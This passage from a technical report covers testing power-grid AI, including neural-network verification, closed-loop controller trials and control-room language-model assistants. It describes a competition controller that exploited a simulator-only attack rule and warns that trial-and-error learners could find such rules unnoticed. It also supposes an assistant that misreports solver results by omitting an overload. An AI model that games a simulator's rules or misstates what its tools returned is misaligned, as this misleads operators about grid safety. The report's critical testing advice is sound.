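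A test that injected single bit flips and looked for infinities would therefore overstate detection coverage on this processor. Erroneous zeros are a particular problem in a fault detector, where a score of zero means no fault. But the simulated defects were permanent, whereas radiation usually causes temporary errors, and the processor was much larger than a relay's. Tung and colleagues cite reports from ordinary processors in which 72 to 98% of bit-flip errors affected one bit, so the right mix of injected errors depends on the chip.

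Beam tests are closer to real conditions, but *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults* (2025) points out that they reveal little about how an error spreads inside a chip, which simulation can show. Beam tests can also expose gaps in the hardware's own checks. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) describes a proton test of a Google TPU in which some results were wrong although the error-correcting memory had reported no errors.

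Testers often inject errors faster than they occur in service, to get results in a reasonable time. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) does this and says its results should be treated as stress tests. Relay tests need the same caution. To get a failure rate, the tester must multiply the share of injections that end in a missed trip by how often the error occurs in service.

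Tests that inject one error at a time can also miss the effect of errors with a shared cause. In the December 2025 study, losing any one relay at the middle substation barely changed the location error. Losing the whole substation, which has four of the grid's eight relays, doubled it to 15.9%. Relays at one site may share a clock, a battery or a network switch, so a single failure could remove all four.

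Testing simultaneous errors in every pair of the grid's 48 measurement channels would take 1,128 cases for each kind of error, and none would reproduce the loss of the substation that supplies 24 of those channels. It is more efficient to list the components that several measurements share and inject a failure into each. The list should include anything the data checks depend on. If the software that looks for frozen readings uses the same clock as the sensors, a stopped clock could both freeze the data and disable the alarm.

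## Proving limits on the output of a learned optimiser

Testing cannot rule out that a surrogate model will output an overload or an impossible generator setting for an untested input. For some neural networks, researchers can prove a limit on such errors over a whole range of inputs. Much of the power-grid work on these proofs concerns surrogates for optimal power flow, where engineers already have equations for the physical limits.

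### The optimal power flow problem

An optimal power flow calculation starts from the demand at every busbar. As Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, state the problem, it

minimises Σ cᵢPᵢ

where Pᵢ is the active (energy-carrying) power from generator i and cᵢ is its cost per unit. The solution has to respect the power balance, voltage limits and line ratings described at the start of the report. The balance applies to both active and reactive power, and every generator also has a minimum and maximum output of each.

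The power balance makes the problem hard because power is voltage times current and the currents depend on the voltages, so the equations contain products of unknowns. A simplified version, called DC optimal power flow, makes the equations linear by holding every voltage magnitude constant and leaving out reactive power.

To build a surrogate, engineers solve thousands of examples with a conventional solver and train a neural network on them to predict the solution directly from the demands. On a grid of 793 busbars, the fastest network that Giraud and colleagues trained was about 60,000 times faster than the solver.

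Training usually minimises the average squared error, which penalises equal errors equally, whether or not the output exceeds a limit. The cheapest settings tend to lie at a limit, so even small errors can matter. If the best setting for a generator is its maximum of 100 MW, an output of 101 MW is 1% wrong but not allowed. An average can also hide a rare large violation. A surrogate that exceeds a limit by 0.1 MW in 999 cases and by 100 MW in one has an average violation of about 0.2 MW.

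Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, compared the violations found in samples with the proved worst case for DC optimal power flow on a 118-busbar grid with a maximum demand of 4,242 MW. The largest generator violation in each test case averaged 8 MW, and the worst across all 100,000 training and test samples was 149 MW. The proved worst case over the same range of demands was 998 MW. All three figures are averages over five trained networks. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) cites a similar gap in costs, with surrogates whose settings cost less than 1% above the optimum on average but more than 100% above it in the worst case.

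### A claim about every input

Verification means proving that a neural network's output stays within a limit for every input in a stated range. In the 118-busbar study, each of 99 loads could lie anywhere between 60 and 100% of its maximum. Testing every combination of only the lowest and highest loads would take 2⁹⁹ cases, or about 6 × 10²⁹, so a proof has to work from the neural network's equations.

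Many of these networks are built from ReLU units. ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A very small network might calculate

y = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x)

for x between 0 and 2. The simplest way to bound y is to work out a separate interval for each unit. Both x − 1 and 1 − x lie between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and y cannot exceed 2. This bound is valid but loose, because the first unit reaches 1 only at x = 2 and the second only at x = 0.

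Splitting the range at x = 1 gives the true maximum. Between 0 and 1, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1. Between 1 and 2, the first unit outputs at most 1 and the second outputs 0. So y never exceeds 1, and it equals 1 at x = 0.

Mixed-integer verification builds this splitting into an optimisation problem. Each unit gets a variable b, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. If the unit's input z lies between l (negative) and u (positive), its output a must satisfy

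a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ ub, a ≤ z − l(1 − b)

When b is 1, these conditions force a to equal z, and when b is 0, they force a to be 0. A solver then searches for the values of x and b that make y as large as possible. If it finishes, it returns the exact maximum and an input that produces it.

The small network has four combinations of on and off. The networks that Venzke and colleagues verified had 150 units and so about 10⁴⁵ combinations, but the solver can rule out most of them in large groups. Bounding the violations took about five minutes on average on a laptop. As a shortcut, the researchers fixed 57% of the units as permanently on or off because those units had never switched in the samples. A unit might still switch on an untried input, so the proof strictly covers the whole input range only if that possibility is ruled out another way.

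Linear bound propagation is faster. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, the upper one being u(z − l)/(u − l). In the small network l is −1 and u is 1, so the first unit is at most x/2 and the second at most 1 − x/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives an output bound of 1. The method gets the right answer without splitting because it tracks how both units depend on x. But the bound is loose at some inputs. At x = 1, for example, it is still 1, while the true output is 0. In a deep network, these gaps accumulate across layers, and the final bound may be far too high.

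Branch-and-bound tightens the bound again. The program calculates a quick bound for the whole range and, if that is not good enough, cuts the range in two and bounds each half. It drops every piece it has proved safe and keeps cutting the others. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. The tool ends by proving the limit, finding an input that breaks it, or running out of time with no answer.

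*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same tool came first. One benchmark tested optimal power flow networks with 69 questions about whether changes around a known workable demand pattern could push a violation past a threshold. The winner proved that violations stayed within the threshold in 62 cases and found violations past it in six others. The third-best tool on this benchmark settled 48 cases.

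A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. Across the competition's main benchmarks, the winner gave one incorrect or unsupported answer, while an unfinished tool gave 955. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to a limit may depend on the software that runs the neural network.

### Two network designs on grids of up to 793 busbars

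Giraud and colleagues first posted their study in October 2025 and later revised it. It covers full AC optimal power flow on grids of 57, 118, 300 and 793 busbars, with every load between 60 and 100% of its nominal value. For each grid, they used 40,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples.

Two designs were compared. The first, a generator network, outputs each generator's active power and voltage setting. A conventional power-flow solver then calculates the rest of the grid's state from those settings, without looking for cheaper ones. The second, a voltage network, outputs the voltage at every busbar, and fixed formulas then give the line currents and generator outputs.

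They trained each design once in the ordinary way, with penalties for violations on the training examples, and once with an extra penalty on the worst-case bound. Linear bound propagation makes this possible because the training program can calculate how each weight affects the bound. For the voltage network on the largest grid, the extra penalty lengthened training from 20 to 28 hours and gave these results, in per unit:

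| Largest violation | Test set, ordinary | Test set, with penalty | Certified bound, ordinary | Certified bound, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 0.01 | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |
| Line flow | 0.09 | 0.08 | 38.3 | 2.12 |
| Generator active power | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |
| Generator reactive power | 0.39 | 0.54 | 3,559 | 6.72 |

The certified voltage bound fell by a factor of about 150 to 0.35 pu, which is still much too large for operation. If a busbar's upper limit is 1.05 pu, the proof rules out only voltages above 1.40 pu.

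The largest voltage violation in the test set was 0.01 pu for the ordinary network and 0.05 pu for the penalised one, so a tester who saw only the test results would have chosen the ordinary network. But the penalised network has a far better guarantee, since its true worst case lies between 0.05 and 0.35 pu, compared with between 0.01 and 53 pu for the ordinary network. Giraud and colleagues conclude that the penalised networks learned the allowed settings more precisely. That may be so, but the results would look much the same if the penalty had mainly made the networks easier to bound.

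The clearest success was on the smallest grid, where the penalised voltage network's certified line-flow violation was zero. This means none of its solutions overloads a line for any demand in the stated range.

### Loose bounds and time-outs

The bound of 3,820 pu for the ordinary network mostly reflects gaps that grew from layer to layer, and no one found an actual violation of that size. On the customary base of 100 megavolt-amperes, such a violation would be 382,000 MW from one generator, about 29 times the nominal demand of the whole grid.

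Time limits can also inflate a bound. The verification tool checks only whether a given limit holds, so Giraud and colleagues ran it repeatedly to narrow down the worst case. Suppose they already know that a voltage violation cannot exceed 0.8 pu. The tool proves a limit of 0.4 pu but runs out of time on 0.2, so the search moves up to 0.3, where the tool runs out of time again. It then proves 0.35 and the search stops, even though the true worst case might be 0.05. The study allowed 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 for the larger ones, and some of the generator bounds might fall with more time.

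Anyone can confirm a violation found by search by running the network on that input. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, the worst-case search on a 14-busbar grid mentioned earlier, found errors of up to 3.7 pu in reactive power. The true worst case there is at least that large, whereas a certified bound gives a figure that the true worst case cannot exceed. A tester should ask for both numbers and for a list of the questions that timed out. If the bound is 0.35 pu and the worst violation found is 0.05 pu, more computing time may be more useful than a new model.

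Using the model over a narrower range than the one it was trained on may also help. Venzke and colleagues found that the worst cases lay at the edges of the range. On three grids, cutting the range from 60–100% to 68–92% of maximum load reduced every worst-case figure by more than 80%. Narrowing the range was less useful for the AC voltage networks, whose certified violations remained large even over very small ranges. Giraud and colleagues attribute this mainly to loose bounds on the products of voltage and current.

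### What the proof leaves out

A proof for loads between 60 and 100% of nominal does not cover a heatwave that raises one town's load to 105%, even if total demand is ordinary. The proof also assumes one grid layout, so covering the loss of each of the 118-busbar grid's 186 lines could take 186 further proofs. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) proposes a method for power-flow surrogates that needs less computation. It reuses a neural network trained on the intact grid and corrects the network's answer in repeated steps after an outage. It also certifies in advance which outages those steps can solve.

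The constraints above also omit the N-1 rule, so they do not ensure that the settings remain safe after a line trips.

Errors in the grid data can also undermine the proof, since it uses the same line data as the model. Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, included some of this uncertainty for power-flow surrogates on grids of 24, 39 and 118 busbars. With power inputs uncertain by up to 1%, they proved that between 72 and 83% of the outputs stayed within the voltage limits. Allowing a 1% error in the line data as well lowered these shares by at most 0.2 percentage points. This is encouraging for small measurement errors, but they held the grid layout fixed, so the result does not cover a breaker recorded as closed when it is open. They also checked only the predicted voltage, so a model that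 always predicted 1.00 pu would pass whatever the real voltage was.

Giraud and colleagues also leave ramping limits, which cap how fast a generator can change its output, to future work. Suppose the network sets a generator to 200 MW at noon and to 400 MW five minutes later, when demand has changed. Both settings may be within the generator's output limits, but a generator that can add only 10 MW a minute will be 150 MW short.

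For the voltage network, the most serious omission is probably the power balance at individual busbars. The predicted voltages imply a demand at each busbar, which may differ from the real one. If they imply 80 MW at one busbar and 120 MW at another, and both really need 100 MW, the total is right but each busbar is wrong by 20%. On the 793-busbar grid, the penalised network matched total active demand to 98.7%, but the average match at individual loads was only 84.9% for active power and 72.0% for reactive power. Ordinary training had given a worse bound but matched individual loads better, at 89.5% for active power and 81.7% for reactive power.

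Customers' demand does not change to match the model's output, so the real grid would settle at different voltages and flows from the ones in the proof. A certified limit on line flow then applies to a state the grid will not be in. Lines with very low impedance make this worse. In an example from the study, a voltage error of 0.01 pu across such a line becomes a current error of about 50 pu. Li and colleagues report power-balance errors separately from line-limit violations in LUMINA, which makes this kind of problem easier to see.

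The generator network avoids the imbalance because a solver calculates the final state. But bound propagation cannot pass through an iterative solver, so for this design Giraud and colleagues could prove limits only on the generators' active power and voltage settings, not on line flows or the voltages at other busbars.

### Correcting or checking each output

Software can correct or check every output as it arrives instead of proving a limit in advance. The simplest correction is clamping, which replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit. Suppose two generators with a maximum of 100 MW each must supply 180 MW, and the model proposes 110 and 70. Clamping gives 100 and 70, which leaves the grid 10 MW short. On a real grid, a balancing generator must make up the difference and may exceed its own limit. In the DC study, the worst generator violation occurred at the balancing generator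 in 18 of 35 trained networks. Clamping also works only for quantities that an operator can set directly, which excludes line flows and most voltages because they result from those settings.

Projection looks for the closest settings that satisfy all the constraints together:

minimise Σ (Pᵢ − P̂ᵢ)², subject to the limits and the power balance

where P̂ᵢ is the model's proposal. In the example, this gives 100 and 80 MW. With the linear DC equations, a projection is a standard problem that solvers handle reliably. *Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer* (2026) describes one version of this kind in the surrogate DeepOPF and another that minimises the sum of absolute changes, but it warns that projection can add a lot of computing time. With the full AC equations, finding the closest allowed point can be nearly as hard as the original problem. A projection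 that uses the DC equations guarantees only the DC limits, so real voltages could still be out of range.

A power-flow solver can check one proposal at a time against the AC limits. It calculates the voltages and flows that the proposed settings would produce, and software compares them with the limits.

*Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction* (Afrin and Ardakanian, 2026) adds a correction step to this check. If the state breaks a limit, the program calculates how each setting affects the total violation, then changes the settings by the amount that would remove the violation if the relationship were linear. For example, if a voltage is 0.02 pu too high and falls by half as much as a generator's voltage setting does, the program lowers the setting by 0.04 pu. It then clamps the settings to their own limits and runs the solver again, up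 to 40 times in all.

The tests covered three surrogates on a 14-busbar grid under four kinds of unfamiliar demand, with 1,000 cases of each. Before correction, DeepOPF's settings met every limit in 79% of the heavy-load cases, 51% of those with a geographic shift in demand, and none of the extreme-weather or light-load cases. After correction, all 4,000 cases met every limit. By the rule of three, the failure rate after correction is probably below about one in 1,300 on similar cases. Correction raised DeepOPF's average time from 33 to 70 milliseconds, compared with 220 milliseconds for a full optimisation.

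The method is not guaranteed to find allowed settings within 40 attempts, and Afrin and Ardakanian have not tried it on a larger grid or a changed layout. It also ignores cost while correcting the settings. But the software can detect when the method fails and reject the output. A solver check can also use the current layout and actual demand, which most of the proofs do not cover, though it still depends on correct grid data.

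*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* argues that using verification to decide whether to adopt a surrogate takes a lot of computation and is too pessimistic, because the worst case is often orders of magnitude worse than the average. This objection is reasonable if software checks every output before use, since a bad output then only causes a delay, but it is much weaker if nothing checks the output, since a bad one could damage a line.

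The choice depends partly on how much of the surrogate's speed the user needs. On the 793-busbar grid, the voltage network was about 60,000 times faster than a full optimisation, but the generator network, which needs a power-flow solver after every output, was only 140 times faster. That is easily fast enough for an operator who updates generator settings every five minutes, but it may be too slow for a planner who screens millions of scenarios, and a tight certified bound would be most useful to the planner.

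## Testing controllers in simulators and on real hardware

A power-flow solver can check one set of generator settings against the grid's limits, but a controller makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the measurements it will use for the next. Recorded data cannot reproduce this because it stays the same whatever the controller does. Controllers therefore need a closed-loop test, in which their actions change the simulated or real grid.

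Suppose a controller adjusts an inverter's reactive power to hold a voltage at 1.00 pu, and each adjustment removes 80% of the error in the latest reading. If eₖ is the error at step k, then

eₖ₊₁ = eₖ − 0.8 eₖ

A voltage that is 0.04 pu too high will be only 0.008 pu too high after one step and 0.0016 after two. Now suppose every reading arrives two steps late:

eₖ₊₁ = eₖ − 0.8 eₖ₋₂

Because of the delay, the controller keeps correcting an error that it has already removed. The voltage swings from 0.04 pu too high to 0.062 pu too low, then to 0.086 pu too high, and the swings keep growing. On recorded data, each of these adjustments would have looked right for the reading that produced it. With this delay, the swings die out only if each adjustment removes less than about 62% of the error.

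### From software simulation to a field trial

Testers usually start with a grid that exists only in software and replace parts of it with real equipment in stages.

| Stage | What is real | Errors it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | The controller's code | Unstable feedback, settings that generators cannot follow | Late decisions |
| Real-time simulation | The code and the clock | Calculations that miss their deadline | Lost messages, behaviour of actual devices |
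| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Also communications and some devices | Message delays, wrong units or signs, device limits, unwanted relay trips | Anything missing from the grid model |
| Limited field trial | Everything at one site | Wrong grid data, effects of neighbouring equipment | Rare events that do not occur during the trial |

In an ordinary software simulation, the simulated grid pauses while the controller calculates. A tester can run thousands of simulated weeks this way but will not notice a slow decision. A real-time simulator calculates each second of grid behaviour in one second, usually in steps of tens of microseconds. If the controller takes ten seconds to respond to an overload, the simulated line stays overloaded for those ten seconds.

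A hardware-in-the-loop test connects real devices to the real-time simulator through their normal wiring and communications. In power hardware-in-the-loop tests, an amplifier also turns the simulator's calculated voltage into a real one, so an inverter or battery can exchange actual power with the simulated grid. The amplifier adds a small delay, which can cause oscillations that the real grid would not have, so testers can benefit from trying the setup with a well-understood device first.

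Real devices also have limits that a simple simulation may omit. An inverter rated at S kilovolt-amperes and delivering P kilowatts can supply or absorb at most √(S² − P²) kilovars of reactive power. For a 100-kilovolt-ampere inverter, that limit is 80 kilovars when its solar panels produce 60 kilowatts and about 31 when they produce 95. The controller may therefore lose most of its ability to lower the voltage on a sunny afternoon, when high solar output is raising it.

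Equipment already on the grid may also react to the controller. Many transformers change their voltage ratio about half a minute after the voltage leaves its allowed range. If the controller responds to that change, the two can keep reversing each other's adjustments. An inverter's own protection might also disconnect it for high voltage before a correction arrives. Finding such problems requires running the devices together. *Demonstration of 17 Industry-Grade Controllers and Relays*, by Patekar, Kabalan and colleagues, describes a microgrid test that combined these controllers and relays with 11 energy resources. *A Data-Driven Voltage Control Strategy for Distribution Grids With Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) describes laboratory tests of a controller that coordinates solar inverters with a voltage-adjusting transformer and three capacitor banks.

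### The 2026 grid-control challenge

Much of the research on learned grid controllers tests them only in software, often in a competition series called Learning to Run a Power Network. The 2026 edition, AI4RealNet, used a simulated grid with 118 busbars, 186 lines and 62 generators. A program had to operate the grid for a week in five-minute steps. The program could switch lines, rearrange connections inside substations, change generator output, curtail wind and solar power, and use batteries. A simulated attacker disconnected lines without warning.

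*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the five top-ranked entries. At each step, the controller lists possible actions and runs a simulation, called a rollout, of taking each one and then doing nothing for the rest of a ten-minute period. It then compares the predicted overloads, wasted renewable energy and costs.

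The controller completed 189 of 208 weeks in the final test, failing in about one in eleven. The true failure rate on similar weeks is probably between 6 and 14%. Because the scenarios were deliberately difficult, this rate does not estimate how often the controller would black out a real grid. The controller was fast enough, with 99% of decisions taking less than 0.77 seconds and the slowest taking 10.2 seconds.

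Tests on another 764 simulated weeks show why generator limits matter in a closed loop. One part of the controller is an existing optimiser that proposes changes to generators, batteries and renewable output. The optimiser alone completed 70 weeks. Another 485 runs ended early because generators could not make the requested changes within their output and ramping limits while keeping power in balance. The full controller, which simulates the optimiser's proposals before using them, completed 706 weeks, compared with 631 when the optimiser was removed.

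### How the controller avoided attacks

The simulated attacker had a list of 22 lines in three regions. When an attack was due in a region, the attacker chose one of the listed lines there, favouring heavily loaded ones. But if any listed line in the region was already out of service, the simulator cancelled the attack.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues used this rule. When no line was close to overload, their controller deliberately opened one listed line in each region and kept it open. They measured the effect by switching off this tactic and repeating the same 764 weeks:

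| Controller | Weeks completed | Attacks carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 | 62 |
| Without deliberately opening lines | 679 | 2,378 |
| Takes no action | 152 | 1,226 |
| Only reconnects lines | 92 | 3,513 |

A program that only reconnected lines did worse than one that took no action. Reconnecting a line is normally sensible, but here it allowed the next attack.

The tactic prevented about 97% of attacks but increased the number of completed weeks by only 27. The controller completed 60 weeks only when it used the tactic, and 33 only when it didn't. One likely reason for the small gain is that an open line leaves less spare capacity for the next failure. On a real grid, lightning can still strike a region when one of its lines is already out, so the tactic would usually reduce spare capacity without preventing other failures. Krame Kadurha and colleagues make a similar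 point about an attacker who can choose another target.

The 189 completed weeks partly measure how well the controller fitted a rule that no real grid has. A competition entry can reasonably use the published rules, and these researchers explained what they had done. But a controller trained by trial and error might find an unrealistic rule like this one without anyone noticing. Before using a simulator's results, a tester should list the rules that exist only in the simulator, change them one at a time, and repeat the test after each change. Here, the tester could have the attacker choose another line when one is already out.

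The test software caused another discrepancy by making the controller behave slightly differently in the local and official tests. The controller estimates how opening a line would shift power onto other lines. In the 764 weeks tested locally, it updated those estimates whenever the grid layout changed. In the official tests on the challenge platform, it took the layout from a copy of the simulation that never advanced, so it used the starting layout throughout.

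### Learned components and small test sets

The controller that completed 189 weeks has no learned decision rule. Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried learned components in three roles and found no statistically detectable benefit. A model that suggested extra actions improved the score by less than their test could detect. The best model for ranking actions only matched the hand-written formula, and a model that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. The researchers limit this conclusion to the models they tried.

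The tests could have missed a small benefit from the learned components. In a comparison of two sets of lines to hold open, the alternative set led by 16.5 points on ten weeks. Its lead was only 0.78 points on the 208 validation weeks, well within chance, and it trailed by 4.2 points on ten weeks in the final phase. The reported statistics imply a standard error of about 1.3 points for 208 weeks and almost 9 points for five weeks. If results for the learned components varied as much, the tests could easily have missed a real gain of one or two points, even with 208 weeks.

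*Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) evaluates a controller on five weeks per grid. The controller is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results over many simulated attempts. A neural network first predicts the worst line loading after each possible action. The method keeps the 64 or 512 actions with the lowest predictions, and a second network chooses among them.

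On a 14-busbar grid, the controller survived all five unseen weeks. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a controller that fails in 45% of weeks would still have a 5% chance of surviving all five. On a 36-substation grid, it earned 94.6% as much reward as a program that simulated every action, and it chose actions about 200 times faster.

The 118-busbar grid, which also had a simulated attacker, was much harder. The controller survived for an average of 435 steps, or about 36 hours of the week. A standard reinforcement-learning controller lasted 9 hours, and a specialised program adapted from a winning 2023 competition entry lasted 60 hours. Learning to predict overloads therefore seems to have helped a great deal compared with standard reinforcement learning, but the controller did not beat the specialised program. Dogoulis and Cordy report only averages over the five weeks, so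 the size of these gaps is uncertain. Their results are also not directly comparable with those from the 2026 challenge, because their controller could take only one switching action at a time.

*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) used far more test data, with about 100 held-out four-week scenarios on a 14-busbar grid. Its best controller searches through possible sequences of actions and survived for 98.43% of the available time on average. This figure uses the best point in each of four training runs, which tends to overstate performance. A version that searched without guidance from a learned model still survived for about 90% of the time.

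### Sandia's voltage controller in Lubbock

Sandia National Laboratories tested a learned voltage controller in simulation, then on laboratory hardware, and then at two sites in Lubbock, Texas. *Reactive Power Control for Fast-Acting Voltage Regulation of Distributed Wind Turbines* (Jimenez-Aparicio and Darbali-Zamora, 2023) describes an early version, which used reinforcement learning to control the reactive power of one of three turbines in a software model of a small wind-power test site. The controller received the voltage at every point in the network and sent a new setting every 50 milliseconds to try to keep all voltages between 0.98 and 1.02 pu. In one example, it kept a voltage from dropping below the US standard's limit when solar output fell and demand then jumped.

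Jimenez-Aparicio and Darbali-Zamora trained it on 520 episodes of 200 seconds and tested it on another 80. The episodes total about 33 hours but use a wind recording of only 47 minutes, so they must reuse each part of it many times. The researchers do not state whether the training and test episodes came from different parts of the recording. If both came from the same parts, the 80 tests are equivalent to far fewer independent tests.

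The later controller coordinates equipment such as inverters, batteries and solar panels. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady*, the team connected it to commercial inverters and a real-time grid simulator to see whether it still worked when messages arrived late, delays that their earlier simulations had not captured well. They then tried it at the wind site and at a Texas Tech University microgrid that includes a data centre.

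In the field, the team ran the controller for one full day and left it off for another. Voltage at the site is typically about 5% above nominal, and the controller brought it closer to the target. Sandia says the improvement is visible in the voltage graphs but does not quantify it. The trial shows that the controller can operate real equipment, but it is weak evidence of how much the controller helps, because the two days may have differed in wind, sunshine or demand.

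Voltage responds to reactive power within seconds, so a better trial could switch the controller on and off every hour in random order. Even a trial that used whole days would be much more informative if the days were paired. If the team ran ten pairs and tossed a coin to choose which day in each pair had the controller on, a controller with no effect would look better in all ten pairs only about once in 1,000 trials.

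The field trial also dealt with a different problem from the early simulation, which mostly concerned low voltages. The trial compared the controller with no controller, but a utility would want a comparison with volt-var control, a fixed rule by which inverters absorb reactive power when the voltage is high and supply it when the voltage is low. Sandia National Laboratories' *Wind Hybrid Integration Platform (WHIP)* describes the learned controller as more precise than this rule because training optimises it for one particular system. That may be true at this site, but being optimised for one system is also a reason to repeat the tests at any other site.

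### Several controllers on one grid

A controller that performs well alone may still cause trouble when others share the grid. The RAND simulations mentioned at the start of the report come from Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper. In their model, some operators generate power and others buy it for consumers. Operators take turns to change their output or demand, and each chooses action a with probability

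exp(T u(a)) / Σ exp(T u(a′))

where u is the operator's own payoff, the sum covers all the actions available to it, and a larger T makes the best action more likely. An operator with AI can choose from every possible action. One without AI can choose only actions close to its current one.

Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 turns for each setting, with one to twelve AI users among the generators and the same number among the buyers. With few AI users, the combined payoff rose and stayed high. As their number grew, the payoff rose faster at first, but in more runs it then fell to a much lower level. The paper gives both three and six as the number of AI users of each kind in the most stable of the faster settings, so the exact turning point is unclear.

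Compared with RAND's public summary, the working paper puts less weight on the struggles of operators without AI and more on the occasional bad choices of those with it. Operators with AI had a full range of actions, so one bad choice could cause a large imbalance that the next operator could not correct. Operators without AI could make only small mistakes, which helped to steady the grid.

The researchers also gave AI users faster decisions, more reliable communications or a stronger preference for the best action, but none of these caused the same fall. When they limited AI users to small changes, the runs settled at a stable level below that of the best runs with few AI users. Limiting the size of each change, which is one kind of action filter, may therefore reduce performance somewhat.

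These results are more useful as a reason to test than as a forecast. The "AI" in the simulations is a wider choice of actions, with no trained model, and the grid has no lines that can overload and trip. Tapia and colleagues also could not fully reproduce the results of the model they adapted. Still, it would be fairly easy to run ten copies of a real controller in one grid simulation, then replace some of them with a competitor's product.

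### Language-model assistants in the control room

A language-model assistant lets an operator ask questions in ordinary words. It can answer by calling other software, such as a forecast database, a power-flow solver or a search of the operating procedures, and summarising the results. The solver makes the numbers more trustworthy because it calculates the flows from the grid's equations, but it checks only the case that the assistant sends.

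Suppose four identical lines supply a city, each rated at 1,000 amperes, and an operator asks an assistant whether one can be out for maintenance tomorrow morning. Under the N-1 rule, the other three must be able to withstand the loss of one more, so the limit is 2,000 amperes. Tomorrow's forecast is 2,100, but the assistant sends a solver today's figure of 1,800. The solver correctly finds that 1,800 amperes satisfies the rule, and the assistant wrongly tells the operator that the outage is safe.

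A tester can catch this error by recording every call and comparing it with one that an engineer wrote in advance. The comparison should cover the line, the time, the demand and any other outages. The tester should also compare the assistant's summary with the solver's output, since the assistant could send the right case and then leave an overload out of the summary. Some questions should lack necessary information, to test whether the assistant asks for it or guesses. If the assistant handles 300 independent questions without a wrong call, its error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

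When an assistant advises an operator, the operator is part of the control loop. In a training simulator, the tester could replace a few of the assistant's correct answers with wrong ones and count how often operators notice before acting. An assistant that can send commands itself needs the same closed-loop tests as any other controller, with a solver check on each command.

### Keeping tests away from the live grid

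RAND recommends that regulators set up sandboxes, where companies can try AI systems before connecting them to the grid. A sandbox is safe only if it is isolated from outside networks. If a wrong setting leaves the test computers connected to one, an action meant for the simulation may reach real equipment.

Devices in hardware-in-the-loop laboratories use the same message formats as live substations, so a simulated trip command could open a real breaker if someone connects the test network to the wrong switch. The test network therefore needs its own equipment and passwords, with no route to live controls. Before each series of tests, engineers can try to send a harmless message to a spare device on the live side and confirm that it doesn't arrive.

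## Explanations and records for operators and regulators

An explanation of a learned model's advice that suits an operator, an engineer or an investigator can be useless to the other two. When a model recommends cutting the flow on a line, the operator may have five minutes to accept or reject the advice. If the advice turns out to be wrong, an engineer may spend a week looking for the defect, and an investigator may have to work out a year later what inputs the model received and what the operator saw.

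### Operator, engineer and investigator

If the model recommends lowering a generator's output by 150 MW, the operator needs to see which limit the change protects, how old the measurements are, whether current conditions are outside the range tested, and what will probably happen if nobody acts. A ranking of 48 inputs by influence would take too long to read.

After a relay has opened a breaker, the operator has to decide whether to put the line back into service. For that decision, the operator mainly needs to know whether other devices also detected an electrical fault.

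An engineer looking for a defect first needs to reproduce the error, which requires the exact inputs, the version of the model that ran, its settings and its training data. The engineer can then change one input at a time and see when the output changes.

An investigator needs records made during the event, because an explanation generated later is a new calculation. If the utility has retrained the model since, the later explanation describes a different model from the one in use during the event.

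### When the EU AI Act covers a grid model

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's web page *Critical Infrastructure* lists AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity as an example. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the act in July 2026, a component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Systems used only for efficiency, convenience or performance optimisation unrelated to safety do not count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

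A learned relay would almost certainly qualify, since its purpose is to disconnect a short circuit before it injures someone or destroys equipment. Most other grid models are harder to classify. To help, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a system qualifies under the draft only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. The draft also covers only utilities that a government has designated as critical entities under a separate directive, so the same model could be high-risk at one utility and outside the rules at its neighbour.

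In its electricity examples, the Commission's draft classifies a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it detects them to warn the control centre of a coming outage, because the Commission regards the warning as one precaution among several. Demand forecasting is not high-risk either, nor are detectors used solely for cybersecurity, which would probably exclude most of the substation-traffic detectors described earlier. Transformer models could fall into either category. The draft treats detecting maintenance needs as a safety function if neglecting them may directly compromise the equipment, but it excludes a predictive-maintenance tool for gas pipelines because other safety systems keep working independently.

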